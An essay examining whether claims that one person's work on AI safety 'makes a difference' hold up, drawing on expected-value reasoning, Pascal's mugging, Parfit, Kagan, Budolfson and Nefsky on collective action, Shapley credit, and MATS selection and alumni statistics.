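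80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* gives an example with higher stakes. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war over four years is 1 in 1,000 under one president and 1 in 500 under the other, that the war would kill 80% of Americans, and that each American would pay $1 million to avoid dying in it. A vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive is then worth about $25,000. If the voter is only 75% sure which candidate is safer, that value halves, because there is a 25% chance that the vote does harm.

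People sometimes object that one vote never decides anything, because courts and recounts settle very close elections. 80,000 Hours answers that each extra vote makes its candidate a little more likely to win the dispute, so the expected effect is the same. Research could work the same way, making a good outcome slightly more likely even if no one can ever name the decisive paper. 80,000 Hours also writes that "most votes predictably have no impact", but still recommends voting in close races.

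### Pascal's mugging

The same arithmetic can lead to absurd choices. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal wants as many happy days as possible in expectation. The mugger claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise he made, however generous. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

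Pascal can refuse the mugger as long as he finds larger promises harder to believe. But if he assigns the same probability to promises of every size, the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to make paying seem worthwhile, however small that probability is.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* sets the mugging in a pub and removes the magic. The mugger asks for a pint of beer, and he argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it. If 10^16 future lives are enough to justify any career with some chance of helping, they may also be enough to justify buying a stranger a drink.

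Whether AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance that the person doing it makes a difference, not on the chance of catastrophe. Many people answer that it can't be a mugging because the danger is so likely. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in the field give ordinary probabilities, such as 10%, 20% or 50%, for human extinction within a decade. Thornley (2026) shows why this answer fails in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. Suppose God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven (heads) or hell (tails), and a stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but handing over the wallet is still foolish because it almost certainly won't affect the coin.

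One qualification, from the discussion below Thornley's post, is that people who mention the high risk are often arguing about what governments should do, and a government plausibly could avert an otherwise likely catastrophe. The inference from "the risk is high" to "you can avert it" is much weaker for a student.

Thornley thinks that a person's chance of averting catastrophe is "high, or at least high enough", because everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. "High enough" may be right, but no published estimate puts the chance at a level most people would call high. A chain of acquaintances gives a person a route to someone powerful, but most messages sent along it will have no effect.

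### How small is too small?

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), Gregory Lewis argues that people sensibly act on one-in-a-million chances all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Any one pilot will probably never need the practice, but passengers don't think pilots are gullible for doing it. Astronomers search for dangerous asteroids even though the chance of a planet-killing impact is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

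Lewis proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold, and says nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is higher than that. Of the seven estimates for a safety career, four are above the threshold, one is slightly below it at 1 in 1.6 million, and two are far below it. Most votes also have a less than one in a million chance of deciding an election.

The philosopher Richard Chappell replied to Lewis that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. If good astronomical models implied that a tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would accept the figure and act on it, but he would distrust a probability that was more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

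A vote in New Hampshire passes Chappell's test more easily than a safety career does, because polls and past elections support the figure for the vote, while the career estimates rest on guesses about how much research lowers the risk. Lewis thought people should respond to weak evidence by cutting the estimate, possibly by orders of magnitude, and then acting on whatever was left. Karnofsky's method does the same, so it can make the expected value of safety work much smaller but gives no reason to set it to zero.

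### Rounding down to zero

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton goes further and would treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise, he warns, people will sometimes "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". One of his examples is the St. Petersburg game. In a standard version, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds £1 to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money would give everything they own to play, even though they would get only £2 back half the time.

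Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for rounding down. Our evidence is often too coarse for us to judge how improbable a very improbable outcome is, and in some of those cases it is reasonable to use zero. This argument doesn't apply to the voter, whose probability comes from a tested model, but it could justify rounding the researcher's probability down to zero.

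Whether a safety career counts depends on where the cut-off is. A cut-off of one in a billion excludes Bostrom's mugger but keeps every estimate for a safety career, while a cut-off of one in 10,000 excludes all of those estimates and every vote in the table above.

High cut-offs also lead to bad decisions about ordinary risks. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who rounds this down to zero has no reason ever to look, but if she crosses without looking once a day for 70 years, her chance of serious injury is nearly one in five. Whether the rule requires her to look depends on whether she considers one crossing or a lifetime of them. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who exclude unlikely outcomes become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and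 between a bad ignored outcome and a far worse one.

### When everyone ignores their own small chance

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen examines whether rounding very small probabilities down to zero defeats longtermism, the view that our acts matter mostly through their effects on the far future. One argument that it does is the "No Difference Argument", according to which people should ignore their chance of personally preventing extinction because it is so low.

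A summary of Kosonen's paper gives a case against ignoring tiny chances. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and humanity has many defences, each cheap to launch and very unlikely to work. Suppose there are 5 million of them, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid. If people launch them all, humanity has a 99.3% chance of surviving. But every operator can say that her own launch will almost certainly make no difference, and if none of them launches for that reason, everyone dies.

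Kosonen concludes that rounding tiny probabilities down to zero does not undermine longtermism. The asteroid case is a strong argument against everybody rounding down as a rule, but a weaker argument that one operator's launch matters. If all the others launch, hers decides the outcome only if theirs all fail and hers works, and the chance of that is about 1 in 150 million. An operator who cares only about results can reasonably ask why the group's 99.3% chance of success should guide her when she controls only her own launch.

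The asteroid case also assumes that the small chances add up to a large one. AI safety resembles it if 100,000 researchers would together lower the risk by 20 percentage points. If they would lower it by only a hundredth of a point, even the whole field has only a tiny chance of averting catastrophe, and citing the group's combined effect doesn't help show that an individual's effort matters.

### Accepting the long shot

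*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends a conclusion most people want to avoid, that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a guaranteed modest one. Philosophers call theories with this implication fanatical. Riley Harris's summary of the paper describes a donor with £1,500 who can very probably save a life by paying for mosquito nets. She could instead support a project to keep valuable life going indefinitely in computer simulations of brains, which is probably physically impossible. If the second project's expected value is high enough, a fanatical theory implies that she should support it.

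Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. One is having to turn down trades that look very attractive. Many people would give up saving one life for certain to get a 99% chance of saving 1,000, and would give that up for a 98% chance of saving a million. After about 1,800 such trades, the chance is one in 60 million, though the number of lives is unimaginably large. Anyone who prefers the one certain life to this final gamble must refuse one of the trades, and it is hard to say which. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism have to let their choices depend on remote events that those choices can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

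Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time, presumably because the gambles that pay off make up for those that don't. This argument works well for moderate odds, but at one in a million, a human life is too short for the gambles to even out. Someone who took 10,000 of them would still have a 99% chance of winning none.

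Philosophers haven't settled the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing account of rational choice and lists four major challenges to it. Two of them, unbounded value and imprecise probabilities, apply directly to safety careers.

### How large is the stake?

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) accepts the method of multiplying probabilities by values but criticises the numbers people put into it.

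One mistake is to confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in a single period. Suppose there is a 1% risk of extinction in every century. The chance of surviving for a million years is then about 1 in 10^44. Raising that chance to one in 100 million, which is only a millionth of a percentage point, would require cutting the risk by more than 80% in each of 10,000 centuries, and a researcher working today mostly affects one of them.

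Another is to ignore background risk, the other dangers humanity will face if it survives this one. If the risk is 1% per century, humanity can expect about 100 centuries, counting the present one. At 10 billion lives per century, averting one microdoom now saves a million lives in expectation. With 10^16 lives at stake, it would save 10 billion, or 10,000 times as many. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect only five centuries, and averting a microdoom saves 50,000 lives in expectation. People who are pessimistic about the distant future therefore have less reason to count on it when valuing safety work today. Background risk reduces the value of that work less if the danger is temporary, as people who worry mainly about the arrival of powerful AI may believe.

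The third mistake is to neglect population dynamics. The number of future people depends on birth rates as well as survival, so a planet with room for 10 billion people may hold far fewer.

Thorstad concludes that correcting these mistakes could lower the value of reducing existential risk enough to threaten the case for doing it. For a single career, though, much of that case doesn't depend on the distant future. Counting only people alive now, a career that averts 0.04 to 4 microdooms, the range implied by expert opinion, saves 320 to 32,000 lives in expectation. An average British doctor saves about three. The weak point in this comparison is the number of microdooms, which Thorstad's corrections don't change.

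### Worth doing, or likely to work?

Even if the defenders of expected value are right, they have shown only that safety work can be worth doing, not that it will succeed. *Expected Utility Maximization* defends the theory while accepting that it can recommend options that "will predictably lose".

If the outcome of the 2008 election was worth $100 per citizen, a campaigner could truthfully have told a New Mexico voter that her vote was worth $3,000 to other people. Telling her "You will decide this election" would almost certainly have been false, because her chance of deciding it was 1 in 10 million. Similarly, a safety career can be valuable because of a small chance of averting catastrophe, but that doesn't justify telling someone that she will avert one. Nor can a student conclude that the work is pointless because she will almost certainly avert nothing, just as a pilot can't conclude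 that simulator practice is pointless because she will almost certainly never need it to prevent a crash.

The arguments bear on the four readings as follows.

| Argument | Reading concerned | What follows if the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Voting calculation | Expected difference | A chance of one in 10 million can be worth an hour of someone's time |
| Pascal's mugging | Possible and expected difference | Nearly any act makes a possible difference, and an invented probability is a poor basis for an expected one |
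| Rounding down | Expected difference | Below the cut-off, a person's own chance is no reason to act |
| Safety engineering | Expected difference and participation | Slight reductions in a small risk are worth making, usually as part of a team |
| Asteroid defences | Participation | A group can be very likely to succeed while each member is very unlikely to be needed |
| Defence of fanaticism | Expected difference | No chance is too small if the stake is large enough |
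| Corrections to the stake | Expected difference | The difference is smaller than leading estimates suggest |

None of them supports the claim that one person's effort will probably change the outcome. Lewis thinks people who work on existential risk shouldn't even want that claim to be true. In aviation, a hero who saves everyone at the last moment is evidence of an "intolerable single point of failure", because a well-designed system can survive any one person's mistake. He hopes protection against AI will become similarly reliable, in which case each person's contribution would lower the risk only slightly.

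## Does taking part count if the outcome would be the same without you?

If a system can survive any one person's mistake, it can usually also do without any one person's help. Philosophers call this a collective action problem, in which a group can achieve something important even though no single member's action seems to change the result. Most messages telling people that their efforts matter recruit them into such groups. For example, a campaign asks for thousands of letters, and a training programme adds one more researcher to a field that already has a thousand or more.

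### The miners and the platform

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. A lift can bring them up if four people stand on a platform to provide enough weight. Five people can help, but one of them, Ruth, could instead save ten other people on her own. If all five stand on the platform and divide the credit equally, each has saved 20 people, which seems better than saving ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without Ruth, so if she joins them, ten people die and no more miners are saved.

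Equal shares can also make a person's help look too small. Suppose only four people, including Ruth, can reach the platform, and she could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Her equal share is 25 of the 100 miners' lives, so she appears to do more good by leaving. But 100 people would die if she left, compared with 50 if she stayed.

Parfit solves this by counting only the difference Ruth's joining makes. She saves nobody if there are four others on the platform, but all hundred miners if there are only three. In the second case, the same is true of each of the other three, so Parfit accepts that each of the four saves a hundred people, though with the others' help.

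If all five people stand on the platform, they save a hundred lives together, though none of them makes a difference individually, as with the seven people pushing the car. Parfit gives a similar example involving harm. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. The man would have died even if one of them had not fired, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Likewise, an act can be what someone ought to do because it belongs to a set of acts that together do good.

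### Harmless torturers and a full water cart

Sometimes each person does have an effect, but one too small for anyone to notice. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer used to turn a switch on one victim's machine a thousand times, which caused severe pain. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Anyone who ignores unnoticeable effects has to say that none of the torturers does wrong.

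Parfit believed that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a great deal of pain in total, spread thinly across many victims. Because many people doubt that pain can worsen unnoticed, he preferred to say that each torturer acts wrongly by belonging to a group that together causes great suffering.

The example has a counterpart in which people help rather than harm. A thousand people each have a pint of water, and a thousand thirsty men are lying in a desert. A cart will take the water to the men and divide it equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. No man would notice the difference, but clearly everyone should pour in their pint. But if the cart holds exactly a thousand pints and is already full when another helper arrives, her pint would only make it overflow. Parfit says that she has no moral reason to add it if she knows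 this, because the group would then be too large. So even a theory that gives weight to what people do together offers no reason to join a group that is already known to be big enough.

Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, says that we never need to appeal to what people do together, because the effects that each person has reason to expect from their own act are enough. A gunman who doesn't know about the other gunman acts wrongly because he has every reason to think that he is about to end a life. A helper who finds the cart half empty should pour in her pint because it gives each man slightly more to drink. On this later view, a speaker who tells someone that their effort matters needs to show what that person's own act can be expected to do, and can't point to the group's success instead.

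### One letter in a thousand

Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that an individual's act usually has an expected effect, even when it will almost certainly change nothing. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. Most purchases don't affect the order. But a customer who has no idea how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered, which is also the average effect per purchase.

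The same argument works for letters. Suppose a member of parliament spends one extra hour on a subject for every 1,000 letters about it. A letter-writer who knows nothing about the total has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding an hour, so her letter adds an expected 3.6 seconds. If 4,000 people write, the member spends four extra hours on the subject, which also averages 3.6 seconds per letter.

Kagan points out that whether a writer makes a difference depends on the total number of letters, not the order in which the letters were sent. If exactly 4,000 people write, every one of them makes an hour's difference, not only the writers of the 1,000th, 2,000th, 3,000th and 4,000th letters. Had any one of them not written, the total would have been 3,999 and the member would have spent three hours instead of four. If 4,300 people write, none of them makes a difference, because 4,299 letters would also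 have produced four hours.

Kagan allows an exception for people who know the relevant numbers. If a customer learns that the butcher will sell exactly 66 other chickens today and reorders at multiples of 25, she can buy the 67th knowing that it will change nothing.

Kagan also thinks that the harmless torturers are a threshold case. Suppose there is one victim and a thousand switches, and the victim is asked whether he is in pain before any switch is turned on and again after each one. He says no at the start and yes at the end. His answer has to change somewhere, so at least one switch makes a difference that he can notice, and each torturer has some chance of being responsible for it. If Kagan is right, there are no cases in which many acts together do noticeable harm but each is certain to do none.

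If this argument is sound, it is true to tell any writer who doesn't know the total that their letter makes an expected difference, but still false to say that it will probably make a difference, because the odds against that are 999 to 1.

### How slack absorbs one person's effort

Kagan's 1 in 1,000 depends on every total being equally likely. The philosopher Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know enough to rule this out. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts a month. Richard always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and his neighbour burns the rest. If sales ever exceeded 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month, which is 5,000 more than usual. For one purchase to produce one extra shirt in expectation, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of pushing sales past 18,000. But sales have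 never come near that number, so the real chance is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat left over, which they sell for dog food. Ranchers who graze cattle on government land tend to raise as many as their permits allow, whatever happens to the price of beef. If the slack is reliable, even a small amount will almost certainly absorb a single purchase.

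For example, suppose a committee will hold a hearing on AI if it receives at least 1,000 letters, and further letters have no effect. One more letter changes the outcome only if exactly 999 other people write. Suppose also that the number of other letters follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50.

| Other letters expected | Chance that one more is decisive |
|---|---|
| 500 | Less than 1 in 10^23 |
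| 800 | 1 in 345,000 |
| 900 | 1 in 890 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 125 |
| 1,200 | 1 in 405,000 |

If every letter got equal credit for the hearing, each one's share would be a thousandth. When the campaign expects to land right at the threshold, a letter's expected effect is eight times that share. When it expects to fall 200 letters short, the effect is about 1/345 of that share. The exact figure in the first row is unreliable, because a campaign that expects 500 letters could be badly wrong about how many people will write, but the chance that one letter decides the outcome is certainly tiny. A vote in New Hampshire is worth much more than one in Wyoming for the same reason, since the result is more likely to be close.

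One reply in Kagan's defense is that Budolfson's customer knows far more than most people do. A letter-writer rarely knows how many others are writing or how many letters it would take. If she thinks that any number of other letters from 0 to 1,999 is equally likely, her chance of being decisive is 1 in 2,000. The hearing then has about a 50% chance of happening and the committee can expect about 1,000 letters, so the average effect per letter is also 1 in 2,000. Budolfson would answer that people are seldom this ignorant. If similar campaigns have always attracted about 500 letters, the letter-writer should use that information.

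Another reply is that slack often shifts with demand. A shop that always keeps 10% more stock than it expects to sell will order more if its sales rise and stay high, so its spare stock absorbs a busy afternoon but not a lasting change in demand. This reply works for shops that adjust to their customers, but not for a rancher whose permit fixes the size of his herd.

Allan Gibbard, whom Budolfson quotes, offers a more general argument. The effect of many acts together is the sum of what each act adds to those before it. If 2,000 letters produce a hearing, their separate additions must total one hearing, so they can't all be zero. This is correct, but it shows only that the effect occurs somewhere in the sequence. Budolfson rejects the further assumption that a particular writer is equally likely to be anywhere in that sequence, and Gibbard's argument doesn't establish it.

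Budolfson is right that there is no general proof that each person's expected effect equals the average. Kagan's answer is a sensible starting point for someone who doesn't know where the threshold is, but evidence about how a particular office, market or company responds should override it. In research, too, an extra contributor may not change the result. If three teams are already testing an AI model for the same flaw, the company will probably find out about it even without a fourth.

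### Can someone help without making a difference?

Kagan and Budolfson disagree about the size of an individual's expected effect, but both assume that this effect is what needs measuring. Julia Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, rejects the assumption that a person can only help to bring something about if she might make a difference to it. Nefsky thinks that some individual acts have no chance of making a difference, and that others have a chance so small that we can ignore it for practical purposes, but she argues that these acts can still help.

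Nefsky gives the example of someone voting for Hillary Clinton against Donald Trump. The voter probably doesn't expect her ballot to decide the election. She still sees it as making some small, real progress towards a Clinton victory, and Nefsky believes the voter is right.

This view needs a limit, or any contribution would count. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that every vote for the winning party is one of the causes of its victory, including votes it didn't need. The blog post *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) accepts this way of talking about causes but questions why being a cause in this sense should matter morally. Nefsky also thinks that being one of the causes isn't enough. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) describes two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no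 change. If the machine already contains $8, putting in another $2 and pressing the button adds to the money but produces no more food.

Under the test Nefsky proposed in 2017, roughly, an act that could be among the causes of an outcome helps if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. Adding a pint to the water cart helps while the cart is half empty and nobody knows how many more people will come, but not once it is full. Similarly, a letter to the committee helps as long as the campaign might still fall short of 1,000, even if that letter is very unlikely to be decisive.

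Nefsky uses the same idea to criticise the common practice of encouraging people by telling them that they will be "doing their part". Suppose a woman holding a pint of water asks why she should give it away if it will make no difference. Telling her that she would be doing her part to relieve the men's thirst answers her only if her pint does something for their thirst, which is what she doubts. Someone could reply instead that giving the water expresses solidarity, but the woman could express solidarity just as well by holding up a banner and keeping her water.

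Other philosophers doubt that Nefsky's account works. *What is the point of helping?* argues that it gives problematic results in some cases, and that if people do have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it isn't the one Nefsky identifies. Her account also leaves unclear how much an act helps. Someone with a free evening might write a letter that helps in Nefsky's sense or teach a neighbour to recognise fraudulent messages. Knowing that the letter would help isn't enough to choose between them; that person also needs to know how much good each is likely to do. Nye (2024) similarly argues that the strength of a person's reasons to take part depends on the expected benefit, even if helping doesn't require making a difference.

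### Dividing the credit

Suppose four people must stand on a platform to rescue a hundred miners. Each of the four can truthfully say that a hundred miners would have died without her, so their claims add up to 400 lives, although there were only a hundred miners. If a fifth person joins, the rescue no longer depends on any one of them, and the claims add up to zero.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way of dividing credit so that the shares always add up to the actual total. Suppose the rescuers arrive one at a time, and each is credited with whatever her arrival adds. Her share is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival. With four rescuers, the lift rises only when the last one arrives, and each is last in a quarter of the 24 possible orders, so each gets credit for 25 lives. With five rescuers, the lift rises when the fourth arrives, and each is fourth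 in one-fifth of the 120 possible orders, so each gets credit for 20 lives.

| | Four rescuers | Five rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit for each | 100 lives | 0 lives |
| Counterfactual credit in total | 400 lives | 0 lives |
| Shapley value for each | 25 lives | 20 lives |
| Shapley value in total | 100 lives | 100 lives |

Shapley values are equal here only because the rescuers are interchangeable. Suppose three people write to a minister, any one of their letters would persuade her to sign an order, and nobody else can sign it. Under counterfactual credit, the minister gets everything and each writer gets nothing, because without that writer's letter the other two would still have been enough. In the Shapley calculation, the minister completes the set unless she arrives first. She arrives first in a quarter of the orders, and then the first writer to arrive completes it.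 So the minister gets three quarters of the credit and each writer gets a twelfth.

The Shapley value is a poor guide to what anyone should do, for the same reason that equal shares are. In Parfit's examples it gives Ruth the same misleading figures, 20 lives when she isn't needed and 25 when she is. It is more useful afterwards, for example to a donor who supported four charities that worked together. If each charity claims all hundred lives, the donor may otherwise believe that she helped to save 400.

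A speaker can honestly use either measure if she makes clear which one she means. If it took all four rescuers to save 100 people, she can tell each of them "Without you, they would all have died" and also "A quarter of the credit is yours." But "You saved 25 people" is misleading, because it suggests that the other 75 would have survived without that rescuer. If there were five rescuers and any four would have been enough, she could tell each of them "A fifth of the credit is yours," but "Without you, they would have died" would be false for all five.

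Using expected effects, calculated before the outcome is known, can avoid double counting. If exactly 4,000 people write to Kagan's attentive member of parliament, each can afterwards claim credit for a full hour of attention, which adds up to 4,000 hours of credit for four hours of attention. But for a writer who didn't know the total, the expected effect of a letter was 3.6 seconds, and 4,000 times 3.6 seconds is four hours. A campaign describing one letter's effect in advance should therefore give the expected effect or the chance of having an effect, not the credit a writer could claim if the total happened to be just right.

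### From "we can change this" to "you can change this"

Parfit wrote in 1988 that if each of us is old, we can't together be young, but "even though each is weak, we together may be strong". Like strength, the ability to change an outcome can belong to a group even if no member has it. A thousand people may be able to get a hearing that none of them could get alone, so "you can change this" doesn't follow from "we can change this".

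Telling people that their efforts matter can still be accurate for other reasons. Each person's contribution may have its own effect regardless of what others do, as each pint does until the cart is full. If the committee needs 1,000 letters and 999 other people have written, one more writer can get the hearing. Some people can also persuade a group to act, which Parfit thought people should consider along with what they could do by themselves. Someone who can persuade three friends to stand on the platform with her can save the miners, even though her own weight is only a quarter of what the lift requires.

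Telling someone "you can change this" is false if they can write only one letter and 1,400 others are certain to write, because the hearing will happen anyway. It is also false if only 300 others are certain to write and nobody else will, because one more letter won't be enough to get a hearing. If nobody knows how many will write, the claim is true only in the sense that the person's letter might decide whether the hearing happens. The speaker should then say how likely that is, as far as anyone can tell.

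The word "you" adds to the confusion, because in English it can mean one person or many. An organiser who tells a full hall "You can get this hearing" may be right about the audience as a whole. Someone who reads the same sentence on a website will probably think it means her alone.

The claim about the group can also be false. For example, ControlAI's "We can prevent extinction if we act now" would be false if no achievable amount of joint effort were enough.

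"Your effort is part of what works" is a more modest claim, and people can check it when the result is observable. Suppose a woman's letter to her member of parliament about AI is one of 1,400, and the member asks for a debate and gets one. The claim is true of her if the letters led the member to ask for the debate, the office counted hers, and the member was still undecided when it arrived. The member's staff could probably confirm all of this. If her letter arrived a week after the member had asked for the debate, the claim is false.

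All of those conditions could hold even if 1,000 letters would have been enough and the debate would have taken place without her. So the sentence can be true even if she made no difference, and it doesn't specify whether her part was a tenth or a thousandth. The word "works" also implies success, which nobody can yet confirm for efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe. If a company has adopted a test that a new colleague helped to build, a research manager could truthfully tell the colleague, "The company now uses the test that you helped to build." The manager could say at most that the test may be part of what works to prevent a catastrophe.

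## What happens to the students who respond?

A student who decides to work on AI safety usually starts by applying to a training programme, and most applicants don't get in. MATS pairs about 120 fellows per round with researchers who act as their mentors. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
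| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage, where mentors review applications | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test or an interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Language models did most of the early sorting. First, a model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Then a model scored the remaining applications for things like research skill and technical ability, which removed 1,187 people, more than any other step. Mentors never looked at the applications of about two in three of those who got no offer.

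MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage of the application. That rate is probably the fairer one to compare with the 5.7% for 2026, because MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes the 2026 pool as completed applications. Three rounds earlier, the pool was only 878.

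Applicants' chances vary around the 5.7% average. MATS's (2026) overview of its selection data found that people with the lowest scores at the third stage almost never made a mentor's list, and that a reference from an AI safety organisation helped more than other kinds. A first-year student with no research experience probably has a chance far below the average, and a doctoral student with such a reference has a much better one.

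### Those who don't get in

An analysis updated in September 2026 examines rejection letters from more than 20 organisations in the field. Almost all told people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot's courses. According to the analysis, neither suggestion helps someone who applied to the wrong kind of programme or has already taken the courses. Many organisations sent the same letter to people who narrowly missed a place and people with no realistic chance. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, instead had seven versions for different kinds of applicant. MATS gave one person who reached the third stage long comments on their test, though language models generated much of the feedback. The letters can't show how many recipients applied again, found other work in the field or gave up.

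*I got into AI at the worst time possible* is an account by someone who left a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 and used a grant to retrain in alignment research. ChatGPT came out two months later, and interest in the field soared. Safety organisations that rejected the applicant typically reported 400 to 700 applications per job. The applicant found it hard to keep justifying the effort by the importance of the work, since other talented people would obviously do it.

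In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of treating paid web design as a side project. She redesigned websites for two safety organisations as a volunteer, took courses and went to conferences. Career advisers told her that the field needed her skills. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract.

Interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field found similar frustrations. One went through an eight-stage, eight-month hiring process for a job managing a small team. Seven said they could no longer sustain the effort, and five had started their own projects. Most volunteered after reading an article about the field's hiring problems, so they may have had worse experiences than the typical applicant.

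If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, the 499 who are rejected spend a total of 1,996 hours. Some learn something useful from applying, but they could have spent those hours on other work. An estimate of what answering a recruitment message achieves therefore has to subtract the value of that time.

### Those who do

Most people who complete a fellowship seem to stay in the field, but much of the evidence comes from the programmes themselves. In a post advertising its summer 2026 round, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. MATS found a similar share in a 2024 survey, in which 49% of respondents had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. But only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all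 of them were.

One outside check, Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, also gives a figure of about 80%, based on more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay used AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition, to decide who counted as working in AI safety, and calls the result preliminary. Clay estimates that around 4.5% of the fellows worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, where they may be speeding up the development of more powerful systems.

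Neither source shows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. Programmes choose applicants who already have skill and commitment, and such people often find another way into it. For example, of the 342 participants in a 2022 alignment course, 5% were working on AI safety beforehand and 37% afterwards, an increase of about 105 people. By one estimate, the course was responsible for only about 20 of them, or 6% of the participants.

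A programme that helps its fellows may still not add much to the field. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills increase what the field can do. A stronger CV can help an employer choose the right candidate, but it mainly moves one candidate ahead of another. The survey attracted the more successful alumni, so it probably overstates the programme's benefits.

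### Would someone else have done the work?

MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, so replaceability should matter even to people who don't judge acts by their results alone.

The simplest way to allow for replaceability is to compare the person who gets a job with the runner-up. By this method, taking a job with 500 applicants seems to achieve almost nothing, because the runner-up is usually nearly as good. In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes presented replaceability this way. It apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), conceding that the argument may have discouraged people from taking valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

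The post gives three reasons why the comparison can mislead. The employer might find no one else suitable and leave the job empty. The best candidate might be much better than the next. And the runner-up does something else instead, which may also be useful. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already shown that this last point leads to a chain of replacements, because the runner-up takes a job that would have gone to a third person, and so on.

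For example, suppose two safety organisations each have one job to fill. Maya would do 10 units of useful work a year in either job, Ben 9 and Carla 6. If Maya applies, she and Ben get the jobs and do 19 units between them. If she doesn't, Ben and Carla get the jobs and do 15. Although Maya is only 1 unit better than Ben, she adds 4 units, because Carla is the one who ends up without a job.

The answer changes with small changes to the story:

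- If Ben gives up on the field after losing to Maya, Carla gets the second job. The total is 16 units instead of 15, so Maya adds only 1.
- If neither organisation would have hired Carla, one job would have stayed empty without Maya. The total is 19 instead of 9, so Maya adds all 10.
- If Carla does 2 units of useful work somewhere else after missing out, Maya adds 6.

Maya's effect could be anything from a tenth of her work to all of it, depending mostly on other people's plans, which she can't see. A commenter on *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* argues that a research assistant has no counterfactual effect if another candidate would have done the job equally well. That is right if the other candidate would otherwise have done nothing useful. But if the two share the same aims, the displaced candidate will probably work on a related problem instead.

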